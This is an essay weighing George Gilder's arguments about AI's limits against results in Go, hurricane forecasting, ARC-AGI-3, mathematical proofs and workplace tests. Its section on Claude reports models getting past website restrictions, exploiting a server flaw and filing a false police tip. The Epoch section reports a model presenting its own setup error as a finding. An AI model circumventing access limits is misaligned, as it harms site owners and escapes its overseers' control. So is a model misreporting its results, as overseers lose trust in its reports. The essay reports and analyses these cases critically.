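Several researchers made a similar point in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, called games "a very, very unusual thing." As an example of a badly chosen goal, he cited Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. Racist insults turned out to engage them best, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. Engagement was only a rough stand-in for what Tay's programmers wanted, whereas the programmers of a Go system want exactly what it is trained to do, which is win.

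Ilya Sutskever, then the research director of OpenAI, explained that self-play is good practice because the opponent is always equally strong and immediately uses anything new that the program has learned. But self-play needs a world that a computer can simulate well. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned of a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and one that a program has estimated. MuZero later eliminated that difference in Go, though its trouble with longer searches on Atari suggests that the difference can still matter.

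Some of the article's examples went out of date within two years, which shows that the limits of AI in 2018 were not permanent. The article said that AI still could not beat people at StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the battlefield, but by 2019 a DeepMind program had beaten top professionals. It also suggested that a machine might learn to fold proteins by reinforcement learning. AI did succeed at that problem, but with a different method.

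George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, made a related point in reply to Kurzweil at COSM. He said that for a program like AlphaGo Zero to work, "a human must define the incentive structure, also encoding the assumptions" (Mind Matters, *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, 2019). He is right, and the same goes for MuZero, whose makers set the reward for a win at +1. But we can't tell how capable a program can become from who set its goal, just as a student can understand a subject perfectly well when someone else has set the exam.

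Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?* (2020), a later account of the same panel, adds in its own words that AI achievements are generally one-offs, and that a chess program does not go on to make progress against COVID-19. That is true of the chess program, but five months before the article appeared, AlphaFold had predicted the structures of six little-studied proteins associated with the coronavirus, and scientists later confirmed one of them in the laboratory.

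Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar distinction for current systems in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so the rejections show that the agents fell short of a professional standard, but not by how much. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, and they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

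Verifiable tasks include more than games. Software that must pass a set of tests has a fairly exact goal, even if people use it in the open world.

### What each position predicts

If Gilder is right, machines will keep winning wherever the symbols are themselves the objects, as in games. Elsewhere they will succeed only as tools, with people connecting the symbols to reality, and no amount of speed or data will bring about the singularity. But "only as tools" can describe almost any success, as it did AlphaFold's, so the prediction needs to include something specific that machines will not do. The most natural candidate is working for long periods in the open world without a person to interpret what is happening.

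People who see games as a training ground differ in what they expect. At COSM, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would have common sense and pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to convince people in conversation that it is human. He expects people to connect their brains to cloud computing in the 2030s and to merge fully with machines by 2045.

Hassabis expects methods from AlphaGo to keep working on problems that have his three features, and to be a critical part of any system with all the abilities of the human mind. He told Manyika that a few more breakthroughs might still be necessary, and that scientists should think of AI as a tool for the next decade or so, which is close to Gilder's view. Fast Company's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* also quotes him admitting that "the real world's a lot harder than a game." One of his tests for true creativity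 is whether a system could invent a game as good as Go. Another is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In early 2026 he said no system could do either.

If the second reading is right, progress will depend on how well people can score the work. Machines should improve fastest where a computer can check the answer and more slowly where only experts can judge it. Progress in a field should also speed up when someone finds a better way to test or simulate the work.

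Success in formal mathematics would not help us choose between these three positions, because all of them imply that machines will do well there. Open-ended work is a better test. If machines became as good at it as they are at checkable tasks, without exact scores or constant human help, that would be evidence against both Gilder's view and the second reading, and it is the result Hassabis expects.

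## What AI has done outside games since the book

Gilder has said that machines should have trouble in several areas outside board games, including the weather, magazine writing and unfamiliar puzzles. He has also said that AI is not creative, though this year's results in mathematics are some evidence against that. The table shows roughly which of the four properties of games each case has. It also includes office work, which Gilder did not mention, because the research group Epoch AI has tried AI models on its own employees' tasks.

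| Case | Symbols are the objects | Rules are known | Score is exact | Practice is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Hurricane paths | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Office work | No | No | No | No |
| Magazine articles | No | No | No | No |

### Hurricanes

Gilder cites climate data and actual weather as an example of symbols that diverge from their objects. Measurements do describe the atmosphere incompletely, and nobody can produce extra hurricanes to train a program on. But a forecast can be scored exactly, because within a few days everyone knows where the storm went.

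AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared it with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through September 6. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

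DeepMind's model alone predicted storm paths better than the official forecasts, which people issue after weighing several models. This counts against the idea that a human mind always has to connect the symbols to reality, though the result covers only part of one season and people still decide what to do about the forecast. The result also concerns weather, where forecasters can check a five-day forecast after five days. Gilder's complaint was partly about climate, and nobody can check a projection for 2080 for decades.

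### Writing and the "consensus engine"

In a short 2020 piece for Mind Matters, "Can a Machine Really Write for the New Yorker?", Gilder rejects the claim that AI can do anything humans can do. He begins with OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever. The New Yorker had raised the question a year earlier in *The Next Word* (Seabrook, 2019), an article about OpenAI's language model GPT-2. At the end of each section, readers could see what a machine predicted would come next. Sutskever told Seabrook, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things."

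Gilder gave his reasons more fully in 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared. He told Gain that AI's answers are "programmed from the past" and called ChatGPT "a consensus engine." This is a fair description of the first stage of a language model's training. The model reads a huge collection of text and guesses each next word, and the training adjusts it to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}),$$

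where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word $w_t$ that actually came next. The quantity $-\log p$ is Shannon's measure of surprise, which Gilder uses in his case against the singularity. The first stage therefore trains the model to be as unsurprised as possible by what people have already written.

Later stages of training can instead use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's solutions and an unusual answer gets full credit if it is right. AlphaGo Zero went beyond the consensus in the same way when it outplayed the network trained on human games.

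No program can score an essay as exactly as a game of Go, so evidence about the quality of machine prose is mostly opinion. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's newest model to make the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. From that single request it produced a video with a twist ending, in which Mollick saw creativity and judgment. He still calls the model only "almost" an artificial general intelligence, because it falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

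That is one enthusiast's view of one video. Epoch's tests used a fixed standard and included drafting short research articles, and no model was good enough to replace an employee. Gilder's answer therefore holds up fairly well for a magazine with demanding editors, if the machine has to work alone. His reasoning is weaker, because a model that has also learned from graded attempts is more than a consensus engine.

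### Unfamiliar puzzles

In *Freedom and the Future*, Gilder (2026) reviews *How Progress Ends* by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and relays two of Frey's arguments about the limits of AI. One is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that tasks people find simple, such as hiking, are extremely hard for robots, while grandmaster chess is easier for computers. The other draws on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test the software engineer François Chollet introduced in 2019 to measure how well a system picks up skills for new tasks.

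Each puzzle in the first version of ARC shows a few pairs of colored grids. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Gilder writes that new skills "entail creativity," and he reports that language models grew ten thousandfold between 2019 and 2024 while their scores on these puzzles stayed close to zero, with one version of GPT-4 at around 5%.

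Gilder's figures leave out later scores that weaken his case. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the summer of 2026, ARC-AGI-3 would have supported his argument better.

The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, guess the goal, learn how the game works and plan a way to win. Human testers solved all of them. In March 2026 the best AI score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Extra actions lower the score sharply because the scoring squares a program's efficiency relative to people. A program that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline to finish a level earns about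 $(1/10)^2$, or 1%, for that level.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the next models, which also scored below 1%, sometimes mistook a new environment for a different game from their training data. They could also see what an action did in one place without working out the general rule. These errors are a strong example of what Gilder meant by answers "programmed from the past."

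The advantage did not last the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, it scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with this added memory, it needed fewer actions than the typical human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games.

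Memory accounts for part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* found that similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Some of the earlier failures therefore happened because the models had to forget their own reasoning, which no human tester had to do.

Astra's notes bear on Gilder's argument about symbols. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and which actions it planned to take. No person told it what the symbols stood for. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, added others for combat and moving guards, and wrote one more to compare its predictions with what happened. It was making a map of an unfamiliar territory and correcting the map when the two didn't match.

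This is harder for Gilder to dismiss than AlphaGo, which had the rules from the start, or MuZero, which needed years' worth of practice at each Atari game. But the environments were still games. ARC Prize itself describes them as having "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. Anyone can practice on the public games, so OpenAI's training may have helped Astra with the format.

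Gilder's point about energy is also stronger here than it was in Go. The 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that a human tester's brain used less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game.

### Proofs and creativity

In the 2023 interview, Gilder said that ChatGPT is "not fundamentally creative." Mind Matters, in an unsigned article about the interview, turned this into the claim that AI can never be creative. The stronger claim is close to his view, since he also argues in *Gaming AI* that computers cannot create.

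In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The proof shows that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, Linford (2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version, but that the 1,147-page written proof had not been released. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof rests on.

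A few days before the physicists' verdict, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a 2008 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. According to Linford's *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, the company's research system, running on an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof by the third day. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a body of data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

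Both proofs drew on earlier mathematics, as nearly all human proofs do. But nobody had found the answers before, so they were not in the training data for a machine to average. Gilder writes in his review that creativity shows itself in "surprising anomalies." By that standard, settling a question that had been open for 18 years ought to count as creative.

Gilder has a better defense in the first row of the table, because a proof checker gives an exact score and machines' success in formal mathematics therefore fits the stronger version of his argument. The Yang–Mills proof even stays on the map in Gilder's sense, since it shows that a theory is consistent but leaves experiments to show whether nature follows it. People also posed both problems. No checker can determine whether a new question is worth asking, and that part of creativity remains much harder to test.

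### Tests of real work

Epoch AI tried to measure how well models do work that has no such checker. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Staff graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a human colleague, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

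The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the models may have met the easier requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

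One of Astra's mistakes is almost a textbook case of confusing map and territory. It had to run a small experiment on other AI models, and it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person with any experience of such experiments would have suspected the setup first.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong reports the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six models met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capabilities. Gilder would expect this gap between the index and the work tests, and it also fits the view that machines learn fastest where success is easy to check.

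The trend is less favorable to Gilder's argument. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, AI failed every task a researcher gave it from his own work. Before the October test, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from it because Fable 5.1 usually got the task right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

A larger test covers freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's. When the test came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The professional still did better on more than five projects in six, but the rate has grown about sixfold on work that has no exact score.

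### Learning without an exact score

Gilder also has some support from Sutskever, the researcher whose optimism he questioned in 2020. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He described two students of competitive programming, one who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practices for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought the models were like a more extreme version of the first.

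Sutskever suspected that companies were making this worse by designing training exercises to resemble the tests on which they wanted high scores. He also offered an explanation of how people manage without an exact score. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours because they can already tell, well before an examiner does, when they are driving badly. Sutskever compared this inner sense to a value function, a forecast of how well things are going. AlphaGo Zero's estimate *v* of who would win was a value function, but it learned from games with exact results. The human sense is far more robust, and it works in areas such as mathematics and coding that are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for.

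This supports Gilder's description of the problem much more than his conclusion. Sutskever thinks machines can probably learn this way too, and he takes people as proof that it is possible, though he allows that human neurons may do more computing than we think. Someone who believes, as Gilder does, that minds are more than matter will not accept people as proof. Since the interview, Astra has learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than typical people needed. This is the sort of quick learning Sutskever said was missing, though his point about exercises that resemble the tests may apply here too.

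### Claude on real websites

A program playing Go cannot make an illegal move, because the software rejects it. Rules on the internet often only express what someone wants, and a capable program can find a way around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases in which its model Claude did so. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around token and fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own tool for fetching pages. It also submitted sensitive forms on real websites.

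Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In July 2026, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and it considers them much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

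These cases support Gilder's argument in one way. A form on a police website stands for a claim that detectives may spend time on, and a program that treats it as another box to fill in has missed the connection between symbol and object. Claude did not behave as a sensible employee would, though Anthropic's report leaves it unclear whether Claude failed to understand the restrictions or understood them and went ahead anyway.

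But the same cases count against his claim that AI poses no threat. If, as Gilder argues, machines cannot reliably connect symbols to things, then giving them the power to act on things is dangerous, and more so as they become more capable. The restriction would have stopped a weak program, but Claude had the skill to get past it and wasn't careful enough to leave it alone.

### The human at each end

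Gilder would probably reply that people still set the task and interpret the result, which is true of every success above. Forecasters decide what to do about the storm, mathematicians posed the conjectures, and the ARC Prize Foundation built the games. But he needs to say how much of the work in between a machine could do before this was no longer a reason to deny that it is intelligent.

Epoch's failed experiment suggests a way to find out. Suppose researchers gave an AI system a broad question and a budget, then left it alone for several months. It would have to choose its own experiments and notice when a striking result came from a mistake in its setup. Other scientists would then judge the work without knowing who had done it, and try to repeat the findings. If such systems regularly did as well as good human researchers, the people who set the question and judged the work would be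 contributing about what a funding agency contributes to a scientist.
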